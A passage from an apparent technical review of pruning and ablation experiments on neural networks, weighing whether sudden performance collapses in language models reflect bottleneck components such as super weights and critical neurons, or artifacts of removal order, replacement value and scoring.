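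Later work supports and sharpens the distinction between tasks. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained them on answers generated by the original models. A Llama model kept nearly 90 percent of its performance on multiple-choice tests, but 63.4 percent on tests that required a written answer.

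Part of the damage was to arithmetic itself. One pruned model calculated 32 × 6 as 364. To rule out trouble writing long answers as the cause, the researchers asked questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only the first digit of the answer. Average accuracy across three model families fell from 72.5 to 29 percent after pruning, and retraining raised it only to 51.1 percent.

Retraining on the tested skill did not fully restore it either. Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the weights of pruned models on GSM8K problems. Llama's score rose from 0.9 to 51.5 percent, compared with 79.3 percent before pruning. Their retraining budget was small, and they do not claim that full recovery is impossible. They also tested Minitron, which had lost half its layers and then been retrained on about 94 billion tokens. After some further training, it scored 23.9 percent on GSM8K, about half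 the original model's score, though its makers report stronger results after more stages of training.

Which layers look redundant also depends on the test used to select them. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) used seven search methods to remove seven or nine layers from three models of about eight billion weights each. The methods mostly removed a continuous run of middle-to-late layers when the goal was to preserve text prediction, and removed more scattered layers when the goal was to preserve answers to common-sense questions.

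Removing layers that were relatively unimportant for one task could severely damage performance on another. Using the simplest search method, Kim and colleagues removed seven layers from Llama 3.1 8B. When they chose the layers to preserve text prediction, average perplexity rose from 10 to 21. When they chose them to preserve accuracy on common-sense questions, perplexity rose to 166, although the model still answered 62 percent of those questions correctly, compared with 76 percent for the intact model. A plateau in MMLU scores as layers are removed therefore suggests that MMLU does not use the capacity in those layers, but other tasks may need it.

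### Cliffs across pruning strategies

*Breaking the Compression Barrier* (Liu, Praveen and Sheng, 2026) argues that if every pruning method causes a sudden drop in performance, the cause may be the network rather than the method. The paper compares one-shot pruning, which does all the removal in one step, with iterative pruning, which alternates removal and retraining. The networks tested included VGG16, an older image classifier built from local filters, and a vision transformer. Both methods caused sudden drops in both networks.

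When Liu and colleagues removed individual weights from VGG16, its performance collapsed once about 98 percent were gone. When they removed whole channels, which are groups of weights that act together, it collapsed at about 90 percent. The vision transformer collapsed after losing about 60 percent of its channels. They concluded that the compression limit is intrinsic to the model rather than an artifact of the pruning strategy.

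Their results show that cliffs also occur outside language models and under more than one removal schedule. But in the main experiments, both of the strategies they compared remove the smallest weights or channels first, retrain the network, and measure accuracy. Gromov and colleagues also retrained and measured accuracy, and they found a cliff in accuracy that did not appear in the loss. Agreement between the two strategies therefore does not rule out that the measurement produces the cliff.

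Removing components in order of importance can also create a plateau without redundancy. Suppose a network has 100 components whose contributions add up to a score of 100. Eighty contribute 0.1 points each, and twenty contribute 4.6 each. No component can replace any other. If an experimenter removes the least important first, the score is still 92 after eighty removals, and the last twenty take it to zero. If the components are removed in random order, the average score falls in a straight line. Any reasonably good ranking would produce the same plateau in this network, so the agreement between rankings reflects the unequal contributions.

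The position of the cliff also depends on the pruning method. With LAMP, a rule that adjusts the ranking from layer to layer, VGG16 still classified 89.6 percent of images correctly after losing 99.43 percent of its weights. That left less than a third of the weights that remain at the supposed limit of 98 percent. Liu and colleagues also developed a method that prunes past the cliff and then restores selected parts. In ResNet20, another image network, this raised accuracy by up to 4.77 points over ordinary pruning at the same level of compression. Performance depended on which parts survived, even when the number of surviving parts was the same.

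In language models, the retraining method matters as well. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that performance collapses when one-shot pruning removes 95 to 99 percent of the weights, but that retraining greatly reduces the damage. At 99 percent, Llama-2-7B reached a perplexity of 19.67 with the paper's own retraining method and 35.53 with the best alternative. Since the pruning limit depends on the training procedure, it cannot be a simple count of the redundant components in the original network.

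Liu and colleagues also report that the collapse was concentrated in a few layers while most of the network stayed relatively stable. This pattern fits the loss of a bottleneck better than a general shortage of capacity. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) similarly attributes the collapse of layer-pruned language models to the loss of a bottleneck, the early-to-middle layers needed to reach any decision.

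### Spare layers and idle layers

Even a plateau that persists across changes of order, measure and task would not show whether the removed parts had substitutes or were unused. Gromov and colleagues' interpretation is closer to the parts being unused. They suggest that current training fails to make proper use of the deeper layers, or that the shallow layers play a critical role in storing knowledge. Neither explanation requires one layer to compensate for the loss of another.

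Research on training supports the idea that some layers are underused. Most current language models use a design called Pre-LN, which rescales the input to each block but not the residual stream. The stream grows as layers add to it, so a late layer's addition tends to be small by comparison. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that very deep layers in Pre-LN models approach identity mappings, which return their input unchanged. In its training experiments, the models differed only in depth, from 12 to 32 layers, and the deeper ones used their layers less effectively.

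An older design, Post-LN, rescales the stream after each addition. In *Mix-LN* (2024), Post-LN models showed the reverse pattern, with early layers easy to remove and deep ones critical. *Mix-LN* calls Pre-LN the root cause of ineffective deep layers. If so, removable layers result partly from the training design, and a better design might leave fewer of them.

Layers that seem redundant may not be idle, though. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B while it processed mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the second half barely changed what later layers computed, but nearly all layers still mattered for the token being predicted. The paper describes the later layers as making important but independent adjustments to the prediction.

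Gromov and colleagues' results could also arise if each layer made a small, independent adjustment, with no layer idle and none substituting for another. Each deletion would make the predicted probabilities a little worse, so the loss would rise steadily, but accuracy would stay flat as long as the right option still scored highest. The spare capacity would then be precision beyond what the test requires, like the slack in El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's theorem.

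A more direct test for substitutes is to replace one layer with another. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) copied the weights of one layer over those of its neighbor and measured how far the model's predictions shifted, using a distance that is zero if nothing changes. In Llama-3.1-8B, 27 of the 31 neighboring pairs scored below 0.05, his threshold for close similarity. In Qwen3-8B, every pair scored at least 0.10. Deleting layer 17 of Qwen3-8B nevertheless raised perplexity by only 2.5 percent, although neither neighbor could replace that layer.

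Replaceability was also a poor guide to which layers Qwen3-8B could lose. Removing three layers chosen because another layer could replace them raised perplexity by 48 percent, compared with 10 percent for three chosen because they could trade places with little effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two selection rules did about equally well.

Passing Garcia's test would not prove redundancy either, because two layers that each add almost nothing can replace each other without affecting performance. The test also fills the removed layer's position with a working copy, whereas an ablation leaves it empty. In some networks, the surviving components offset part of the damage, an effect called self-repair, but a flat curve alone does not show that this happened.

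To call layer 17 of Qwen3-8B redundant, researchers would have to identify a function it performs, find another component that performs that function when the layer is removed, and show that the function fails when both are removed. If no such component exists, the layer either did nothing or contributed too little for the test to detect.

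## The case for a bottleneck

If a cliff marks the loss of a bottleneck, removing the bottleneck first would cause a collapse with no plateau before it. The clearest evidence would therefore be a collapse after removing a tiny fraction of the network's components. Losing three components out of a billion cannot use up a network's general spare capacity, so the failure must have something to do with those three. Several groups have produced such collapses in language models, in one case by changing a single number.

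### One weight among billions

The down-projection, the last step of an MLP block, turns the neurons' activations into the list of numbers that the block adds to the residual stream. Each of its weights links one neuron to one entry in that list. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one such weight in an early layer of Llama-7B to zero. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70 to 35 percent, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. When they instead kept that weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest others, accuracy fell by less than one point. They call a weight with such a large effect a super weight, and found between one and six in each model they list.

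The super weight multiplies an activation that is already large, producing a huge number in one entry of the residual stream. That number stays the same size through all the later layers, whatever the prompt. When Yu and colleagues restored it by hand while keeping the weight at zero, the model regained about 42 percent of the lost accuracy. Losing that one number therefore caused much of the damage, but more than half came from other effects of removing the weight.

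Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed published super weights in five models, and perplexity rose from below 14 to more than 3,500 in each. Zeroing the two largest down-projection weights in five other models had no measurable effect, and they conclude from this that the phenomenon is not universal. But the super weight in Llama-7B was not the largest weight either, so this second result shows only that size is a poor way to find such weights.

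One of the five collapses also reverses the pattern in Gromov and colleagues' retrained models, where accuracy collapsed but the loss did not. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, but accuracy on a four-option science test fell only from 73 to 60.5 percent. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that a model can still choose the likeliest of four fixed answers when its ability to write is severely damaged.

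A bottleneck can sit among components that barely affect the model's performance. In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) chose the five most active neurons in one early layer of Llama-3.1-405B and zeroed the weights leading into them. Average accuracy on five tests fell from 81 to 38 percent, which is about chance level. When they instead kept those five neurons and disabled all the others in the layer, accuracy was 76 percent. If the layer's neurons were removed one by one, with these five last, accuracy would stay nearly level for a very long time and then drop sharply.

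The effect varies between models. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3, keeping only the five neurons lowered accuracy from 80 to 59 percent. Mixtral, which sends each token through only some of several parallel MLP blocks called experts, declined considerably after losing fifty neurons but did not break down completely. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a very small number of experts are pivotal in models of this kind.

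### Three neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for small sets of vital neurons in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They use "neuron" broadly, for any output of a matrix in the attention and MLP blocks. To rank the neurons, they added random noise to the numbers that represent a 30-token text, repeated this 100 times, and measured how much each neuron's activation changed on average. They then zeroed more and more neurons, starting from the top of the ranking, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

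The search stopped after finding 3 to 45 critical neurons. In Qwen2.5-72B, which has more than 1.1 billion neurons by the paper's count, ablating three raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to about 22,400. Three models of about this size scored zero on all seven benchmarks after losing their critical neurons. One of them, a Llama model, answered simple factual questions with strings of backslashes.

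The critical neurons appear to be stable within each model. Qin and colleagues found the same ones whatever text they used, as long as it had at least about ten tokens. Zeroing the same positions also broke related models with different further training. Most of the neurons are in the down-projections of the first and last few layers, so each is one entry in the vector that an MLP block adds to the residual stream. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) also reports a very sparse set of neurons whose removal makes models collapse, and finds that pretraining largely determines which ones they are.

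Some models fail less dramatically than the 72-billion-parameter one. Qin and colleagues had to remove 45 neurons from Qwen2.5-32B to increase its perplexity at least tenfold, from 7.4 to 101. When they required a hundredfold increase, their search found no sufficient set within 1,000 neurons. In Gemma-7B, removing three neurons met every threshold they tried, up to an increase of twenty orders of magnitude. They therefore use "collapse" for very different amounts of damage.

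For comparison, Qin and colleagues zeroed up to 1,000 randomly chosen neurons in three of the largest models, and perplexity, averaged over ten trials, rose gradually. This confirms that the collapse depends on which neurons are zeroed, not how many. The result is weak evidence of how the models would respond to more extensive random damage, because a random draw of 1,000 from Qwen2.5-72B's 1.1 billion neurons has less than a three-in-a-million chance of including any of its three critical ones.

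They also zeroed the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons in other parts of three small models, and describe the damage as mild. That is true of the attention blocks in Llama-3.2-3B, where perplexity rose from 13.5 to 14.8. But zeroing neurons in the earlier matrices of the same model's MLP blocks raised perplexity to 498, a 37-fold increase that would count as a collapse by their tenfold criterion. The down-projection is by far the most fragile part, but the earlier MLP matrices can be fragile too.

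These results are strong evidence of fragility, just as removing the most connected nodes shows how fragile a network with hubs is. The ranking is meant to cause failure with as few removals as possible. But the cumulative curve alone doesn't show how the removed neurons relate to each other. If perplexity jumps at the fourth removal, removing that neuron alone might have caused the same jump.

### Every subset of four neurons

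Qin and colleagues settled this for two small models by zeroing every possible subset of the four critical neurons:

| Neurons zeroed | Number of subsets | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| One | 4 | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Two | 6 | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Three | 4 | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1 | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

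Performance collapses only when all four neurons are ablated, so they form a minimal cut set. In the smaller model, ablating any one of them alone raises perplexity by at most about 3 percent.

Removing the four neurons together raises perplexity far more than their separate effects predict. If their contributions were independent, the four small increases in loss would add, so the corresponding increases in perplexity would multiply. In Llama-3.2-1B, that would give a perplexity of 19.6, but Qin and colleagues measured 1.59 million.

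They explain the collapse as a "cooperative dependency" and suggest that the four neurons form a tightly coupled circuit in which each needs input from the others. But in such a circuit, removing any one neuron would disable the whole circuit, and perplexity would jump at the first removal. Instead, the neurons behave like substitutes, since any one of the four, left on its own, keeps perplexity below 25 in the smaller model and close to 30 or lower in the larger one.

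The smaller steps in the table also fit this reading. In Llama-3.2-1B, the first removal raises the average loss by about 0.02, the second by 0.05, the third by 0.2 and the fourth by 11. Each neuron matters more when fewer of its substitutes remain. The substitutes don't have to be equally good. In Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity is 15.4 when one neuron is the only one left and 30.2 when another is.

The four neurons are therefore individually redundant but form a bottleneck as a group. Both explanations of the cliff are correct here, because the network needs at least one of the four to perform the function, and performance collapses when the last one is removed. The experiment rules out only the simplest bottleneck explanation, in which the last neuron removed was indispensable from the start.

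Random ablation would make such a set almost impossible to detect. Removing a random fraction f of all neurons removes all four with a probability of about f⁴, which reaches one half only when f is 84 percent. The model would fail for other reasons long before that.

Qin and colleagues report the full subset test only for these two models. In the others, the critical set is whichever neurons were at the top of the ranking when the search stopped. Some of the 45 neurons in Qwen2.5-32B may contribute nothing to the damage, and a smaller set of lower-ranked neurons could cause as much damage.

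The test also helps interpret the failed search for super weights. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two large weights in each of five models, including Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, without effect. Qin and colleagues found critical sets in the instruction-tuned versions of both Llama models, but these sets have four members, and removing any two barely changes perplexity. A search that removes only one or two components can therefore miss a bottleneck even when they belong to it.

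### Zero as a replacement value

All these collapses come from setting something to zero. Qin and colleagues checked whether other changes do as much damage, but only by rescaling the critical neurons' activations. They report no test with mean or resample replacement. In Llama-3.3-70B, where the critical set has seven neurons, multiplying the activations by a fixed factor gave these results:

| Factor | Perplexity |
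|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 5.5 |
| 0.8 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 |
| −1 | 25.8 |

They conclude that zeroing is the most effective way to disrupt the model. The last row suggests, more specifically, that later layers depend more on having a large value in these positions than on having the right one. Reversing the sign of every activation inverts whatever information the neurons carried about the text but leaves the size of the activations unchanged, and the model still partly works. Performance also drops sharply between 0.5 and 0.3, even though all seven neurons are still active, so their combined output may have to stay above some level.

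The size of the perplexity supports the same conclusion. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, about 128,000 for the Llama-3 models. A perplexity in the millions is much worse, because the damaged model assigns extremely low probabilities to the correct tokens in addition to losing information about them. In Li and Janson's terms, this looks more like spoofing than deletion.

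Replacing the critical neurons' activations with their mean instead of zero could therefore give a very different result. If these neurons produce nearly the same large value on every text, as the super weight does in Llama-7B, the mean would supply that value and the collapse might disappear. The mean would have to come from the right token positions, because the massive activations found in many language models occur at only a few tokens, and averaging over all positions would dilute them. Without such a test, the experiments show only that these models fail when the neurons are set to zero, not that the models depend on anything the neurons compute about the particular text.

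### The same collapse in models that read images

In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tried a similar search on two models that describe images. In LLaVA-1.5, zeroing four down-projection outputs raised perplexity from 2–3.3 to more than 10,000 for all ten kinds of object they tested. The four outputs were the same each time, two near the start of the language model and two near its end. Zeroing four randomly chosen neurons had a negligible effect.

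The other model, InstructBLIP, collapsed only after losing between 1,000 and 14,400 such outputs, depending on the object in the picture. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that InstructBLIP is more robust, but they ranked the two models' neurons differently. For LLaVA they used only the size of the activations, whereas for InstructBLIP they multiplied this by a gradient, which estimates how strongly a small change in the neuron would affect the loss. Qin and colleagues found that ranking by gradients missed the critical neurons in their models, so InstructBLIP may have a small critical set that this method ranked low. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds a set large enough to cause a collapse, not necessarily the smallest one.

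The damage in LLaVA began before the perplexity cliff. Removing neurons from an earlier matrix of the MLP blocks steadily reduced the match between the model's description and the image over the first four removals, while perplexity stayed stable. Both measures worsened sharply at the fifth removal.

Removing parts of the vision encoder had a different effect. LLaVA lost the ability to identify what was in the picture only after 17 to 30 percent of the encoder was gone, and its perplexity rose at most about fourfold. The bottleneck is in the model's ability to produce text at all, whatever the subject.

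### Layers before and after the decision

These sudden drops come after a few removals, made in an order chosen to find a weak point. Layer pruning, by contrast, can remove almost half of a Llama-2 model before accuracy collapses. To explain that much longer plateau by a bottleneck, we would have to identify the part of the model that the pruning finally reached.

*Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, by Shi, Liu and colleagues, proposes an answer for multiple-choice questions. After each layer, they apply the model's final output step to the residual stream as it stands, which gives a score for every answer option as if the network ended there. The decision margin at layer l is

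DM(l) = average over questions of (score of the correct option − highest score of a wrong option).

It works like a logit difference measured at every depth. A negative margin means that, on average, some wrong option is ahead.

In the intact models, the margin was negative through the early layers and then turned positive over a short stretch. The transition came at layer 18 of 32 in Llama3-8B, layer 19 of 32 in Llama2-7B and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. The paper calls the layers before it the silent phase and those after it the decisive phase. The silent layers still do some processing. In the earliest ones, the provisional answer was almost always the same option whatever the question, and the answers became more varied as the transition approached.

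Shi and colleagues then removed layers one at a time, always choosing the layer that changed the direction of the residual stream least and re-ranking the rest after each removal. If accuracy dropped suddenly, they restarted from a different set of removed layers, so the procedure favors long plateaus. While they removed layers only from the decisive phase, the margin shrank but still turned positive. Once they began removing layers from the silent phase, the margin stayed negative all the way to the output.

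The removal lists for the two Llama models fit this account closely. Llama3-8B first lost the eleven layers from 18 to 28, then layer 17, just before the transition. The resulting model, with 37.5 percent of its layers gone, is one of the paper's examples of collapse. Llama2-7B first lost layers 19 to 29, then layer 14, and it too had collapsed with twelve layers gone.

Qwen3-4B fits less well. The fourth layer removed from it was layer 2, deep in the silent phase, yet the paper lists the resulting model among those that had not collapsed. Pruning the silent phase therefore does not always cause the immediate collapse that the paper's abstract claims.

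Across models and tasks, the depth of the transition correlated at −0.96 with the share of layers that could be removed before the collapse. An earlier transition leaves more decisive layers to remove, about 40 percent of the network in the Llama models compared with 17 percent in Qwen3-4B. However, the correlation rests on only three models, two of which have their transitions at almost the same depth, so it mostly reflects the difference between the two Llamas and Qwen, which may also differ in other relevant ways.

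Other measurements support the idea that collapsed models retain the relevant information but fail to select an answer. After half of Llama3-8B's layers were removed, its final residual stream, averaged over the text, still most resembled layer 24 of the intact model. At the token where the model has to answer, it most resembled layer 9. Further training helped when 37.5 percent of the layers were pruned, but at 40.6 percent and above it no longer made the margin positive.

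Shi and colleagues also found that adding a little random noise reduced the margin much more in the silent phase than in the decisive phase. They interpret this as fragility, but noise added early also passes through more layers before the output, so it has more chances to grow.

A more direct experiment was to remove one or two layers near the transition from an otherwise intact Llama3-8B. Average accuracy on seven tests was 69 percent without layer 17, 76 percent without layer 19, and 59 percent without both 17 and 18. The layers just before the transition therefore matter more than those just after it. The paper calls the transition region a bottleneck, but even without the most damaging pair of layers, the model kept most of its performance and scored far above the roughly 36 percent expected from guessing.

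Removing layer 17 coincided with a collapse only after eleven later layers had been removed. The paper attributes the collapse to the pruned network having too few layers left to reach the transition. If so, the later layers had been able to make up for some of what layer 17 does. A useful check would be to keep layer 17 and remove a different layer as the twelfth. If the model still worked, layer 17 would be a bottleneck at that stage, although it was not one in the intact network. If the model collapsed anyway, the number of layers left would matter more than which one was removed last.

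## The case that the measurement makes the drop

The shape of an ablation curve can depend on the order in which a researcher removes layers, the replacement value and the performance measure. For example, keeping layer 17 of Llama3-8B and removing another layer in its place would change only the order of removal. If these choices produce a sudden drop, a researcher who chooses differently should be able to move, flatten or eliminate it without changing the network.

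### One system, three removal orders

In a hypothetical system of 100 units, the outputs add up to 100 points. Ten units contribute 8 points each, and the other 90 share the remaining 20 equally, about 0.22 each. The system succeeds at its task while the sum exceeds 50. No unit does more when another is missing, so the system has no substitutes. It also has no single vital unit, because removing any one lowers the sum by at most 8 points.

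If an experimenter removes the largest units first, the sum is 52 after six removals and 44 after seven, so the system fails at the seventh. If the smallest go first, the first ninety removals lower the sum by only 20. It then falls by 8 at a time, reaching 56 after 93 removals and 48 after 94. An experimenter who saw only the first curve would suspect that the system depended on a few vital parts, while one who saw only the second would suspect a huge reserve of spares.

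When removals are made in random order, the system fails after about 50 on average, and the average curve has no sudden drop. The system still works in 96 percent of random orders after 30 removals, 85 percent after 40, 15 percent after 60 and 4 percent after 70.

The pass mark affects the result too. Any seven of the ten large units form a minimal cut set, because removing all seven makes the task fail but removing only six does not. With a pass mark of 90, any two would form one. The units behave identically in both cases, so a cut set found with a pass-or-fail test depends partly on the test.

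### Selective, random and reverse pruning

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, compared three removal orders in four Qwen2.5 models. Two specialize in mathematics and two in writing code, and each pair has one model with 1.5 billion weights and one with 7 billion. The researchers recorded how active each MLP neuron was on prompts from the model's own task and on prompts from two other tasks, questions about a passage and everyday conversation. They gave each neuron the score

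S = (mean activation on own task − mean activation on other tasks) / standard deviation.

Selective pruning removed the lowest-scoring neurons in every layer, reverse pruning removed the highest-scoring ones, and random pruning removed neurons regardless of score. Deleting a neuron has the same effect as setting its activation to zero.

Under reverse pruning, the models were close to failure with about 5 percent of their neurons removed and had lost all accuracy by about 10 percent. Under selective pruning, the larger mathematics model still solved 58 percent of GSM8K problems after losing 35 percent of its neurons, compared with 94 percent when intact. Random pruning did more damage than selective pruning at every pruning level.

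Siam and colleagues conclude that critical information is concentrated in a small part of the network. The neurons clearly contribute unequally, but unequal contributions are enough to produce both curves, as in the additive system. Ten percent of the larger model's MLP neurons is tens of thousands of neurons, so the collapse isn't evidence of a bottleneck as small as the sets that Qin and colleagues found.

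The effect of order reversed on the other two tasks, where selective pruning did the most damage and reverse pruning left performance fairly stable. A ranking from least to most important therefore applies only to the task used to produce it. The reversal also suggests that reverse pruning did not simply disrupt all later calculations. However, these two tasks were scored by how similar in meaning the pruned model's answers were to the original model's, which is more lenient than marking a mathematics answer right or wrong.

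Siam and colleagues report that accuracy declines more steeply once selective pruning passes 15 to 20 percent. The larger mathematics model lost about 3 points for each additional 5 percent of neurons pruned between 10 and 25 percent, then 14 points between 25 and 30 percent. The smaller code model had its largest single loss, 15 points, over the first 5 percent. The four models therefore do not share a clear threshold.

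Part of the decline may come from the ranking. The score measures how much a neuron prefers one task over the others, not how much it contributes. Siam and colleagues point out that a neuron useful for both kinds of task can score low and be among the first removed.

A programming error can also make a ranking wrong. An attention block combines its heads' outputs by multiplying them by a shared matrix, so each number it returns mixes contributions from every head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that was meant to ablate a single head but instead zeroed a slice of the output after this mixing. In GPT-2 small, the resulting importance scores had a correlation of only 0.057 with scores from a correct ablation, and the two top-five lists shared no heads. An ablation curve based on the faulty ranking would show the effect of removing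 heads in an order almost unrelated to their importance.

### What retraining hides

Siam and colleagues then trained the pruned models further on problems from their own tasks. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by the two larger models after selective pruning:

| Neurons removed | Mathematics, before retraining | Mathematics, after retraining | Code, before retraining | Code, after retraining |
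|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – | 85 | – |
| 10% | 92 | 93 | 79 | 82 |
| 20% | 86 | 88 | 66 | 78 |
| 25% | 83 | 86 | 60 | 78 |
| 30% | 69 | 81 | 51 | 72 |
| 35% | 58 | 74 | 43 | 68 |

Retraining makes the curves much flatter. The code model lost 26 points over the first 25 percent of neurons removed before retraining and 7 points after it, a decline small enough that it could be mistaken for a plateau. But the intact models did not get the extra training, so the comparison doesn't separate repairing the damage from the benefit of more training. In the smaller code model, the retrained version scored 49 with 5 percent of its neurons missing and 51 with 15 percent missing, an increase that spare capacity alone cannot explain.

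Retraining can also make a cliff visible. Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, trained small networks to recognize handwritten characters and removed their smallest weights in 5,000 equal steps, retraining after each one. A four-layer network kept most of its accuracy until only about 1 percent of its connections remained, and then collapsed. They report that skipping retraining degraded performance rapidly and obscured the critical behavior.

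The long plateau therefore comes from a series of networks, each trained to work with slightly fewer connections than the one before. It does not show that 99 percent of the original network's connections were spare.

### How much damage the replacement value does

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an attention head's output into a fixed average and a part that varies with the input:

A(x) = μ + δ(x).

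Mean ablation removes only δ(x), the deviation of a component's output from its mean, so it has almost no effect when that output hardly varies. Zeroing the same component can still greatly reduce performance.

Li and Janson found a way to measure how much of the damage comes from the replacement value. Replacing a component's output with a constant a increases the loss by an average of g(a). Replacing it with a value drawn at random, independently of the input, increases the loss by the average of g over the values drawn. That average cannot be lower than the minimum of g, so no replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than the best constant. The best constant also gives the model no information about the input, so any damage beyond that minimum must come from the replacement value rather than from the lost information.

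They measured this minimum for the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the task of filling in "John". For the median component, it was 11 percent of the damage done by zero ablation, 33 percent of that done by mean ablation and 18 percent of that done by resampling. Roughly nine tenths of that component's apparent importance under zero ablation was therefore an effect of inserting zero.

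These figures are for ablating one component at a time. When dozens of components are zeroed, such effects may accumulate until the later layers receive inputs unlike any they received in training. The model could then fail suddenly even if each ablated component had carried little information.

### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest case of a collapse that depends on the replacement value. In Llama-2-7B, a typical number in the residual stream is about 0.2 in size, but up to four numbers are thousands of times larger. These large numbers always occupy the same two positions in a token's list of numbers, and they appear only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

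The researchers set these few massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five tests fell from 69 to 37 percent. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values had no effect. Setting the massive activations to their average over 100 texts instead left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 69 percent.

The model therefore needs these numbers, but it does not use them to distinguish one text from another. The largest averaged about 2,557 across texts, with a standard deviation of 141. A number that varies so little from text to text carries almost no information about the text. Sun and colleagues compare massive activations to a bias, the constant b in a formula such as y = Wx + b, which is the same whatever the input x.

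A simplified calculation shows why removing a constant can be so destructive. Before each block, models of this kind divide every token's list of numbers by its root mean square. Suppose a list has 4,096 entries, one equal to 2,560 and the rest equal to 0.2. Its root mean square is about 40, so each small entry becomes 0.005. If the large entry is set to zero, the root mean square drops to 0.2 and each small entry becomes 1. Changing that one entry therefore makes thousands of the block's inputs 200 times larger than usual.

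Later work supports the view that these values are constants. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced massive activations to one layer in each model they examined. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector pointed in nearly the same direction after that layer, regardless of the input. Qwen3-4B adds no special token at the start of a text, so a fixed starting token cannot explain this.

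Not every model depends on its massive activations, however. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on 17 models that have them. Six of these give the following perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Intact | Massive activations set to zero | Massive activations set to their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
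| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Setting massive activations to zero raised perplexity into the thousands or far beyond in six of the 17 models, to between 100 and 175 in three, and by at most about 11 percent in the other eight. Replacing them with their mean did little or no harm in any of the models. Owen and colleagues found nothing that clearly predicts which models will collapse, so neither the presence of a massive activation nor its size shows that a model needs it.

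Some of the collapses that Qin and colleagues produced may have the same cause. Two of their models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2. Owen and colleagues found that the standard versions of both collapse when massive activations are zeroed but are unaffected when those activations are replaced with the mean. But nobody has shown that the critical neurons produce the massive activations, and some of those neurons are in the last few layers, where massive activations normally fade.

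Zero ablation and mean ablation sometimes produce similar drops. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K. The score fell by 41 percent when their outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36 percent when they were replaced with their means. Ablating five random heads lowered it by about 6 percent. Mean ablation preserves any constant these heads supply, so most of the damage must come from losing the part of their output that varies with the problem.

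*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* ran a similar check, replacing damaged weights with the average weight of their matrix instead of zeros, and got nearly the same results. This check is less informative because the average was tiny compared with the weights it replaced, so the two treatments were almost identical.

### How a smooth decline becomes a cliff

Suppose a model must choose between two names, and removing a head always lowers its logit difference by 0.1. The average over all questions starts at 5, so it reaches zero after 50 removals. Accuracy counts the questions on which the difference is still positive, which depends on how much the questions vary. If their logit differences follow a normal distribution, the results are:

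| Heads removed | Average logit difference | Accuracy if the standard deviation is 0.5 | Accuracy if the standard deviation is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 100% | 99% |
| 20 | 3.0 | 100% | 93% |
| 40 | 1.0 | 98% | 69% |
| 45 | 0.5 | 84% | 60% |
| 50 | 0.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 55 | −0.5 | 16% | 40% |
| 60 | −1.0 | 2% | 31% |
| 80 | −3.0 | 0% | 7% |

Removing each head does the same damage, yet accuracy on the more uniform questions barely changes for the first 40 removals and then collapses within the next 20. On the more varied questions, the same model's accuracy declines gradually. The drop is steeper on the uniform questions because they are more alike, and experimenters often make test questions very similar by filling one sentence template with different names.

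Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made a related argument about growth rather than damage. Researchers had reported emergent abilities, skills that seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the models were improving smoothly and that the scoring created the jump. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only when all L of its tokens are right, its score is roughly

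p^L.

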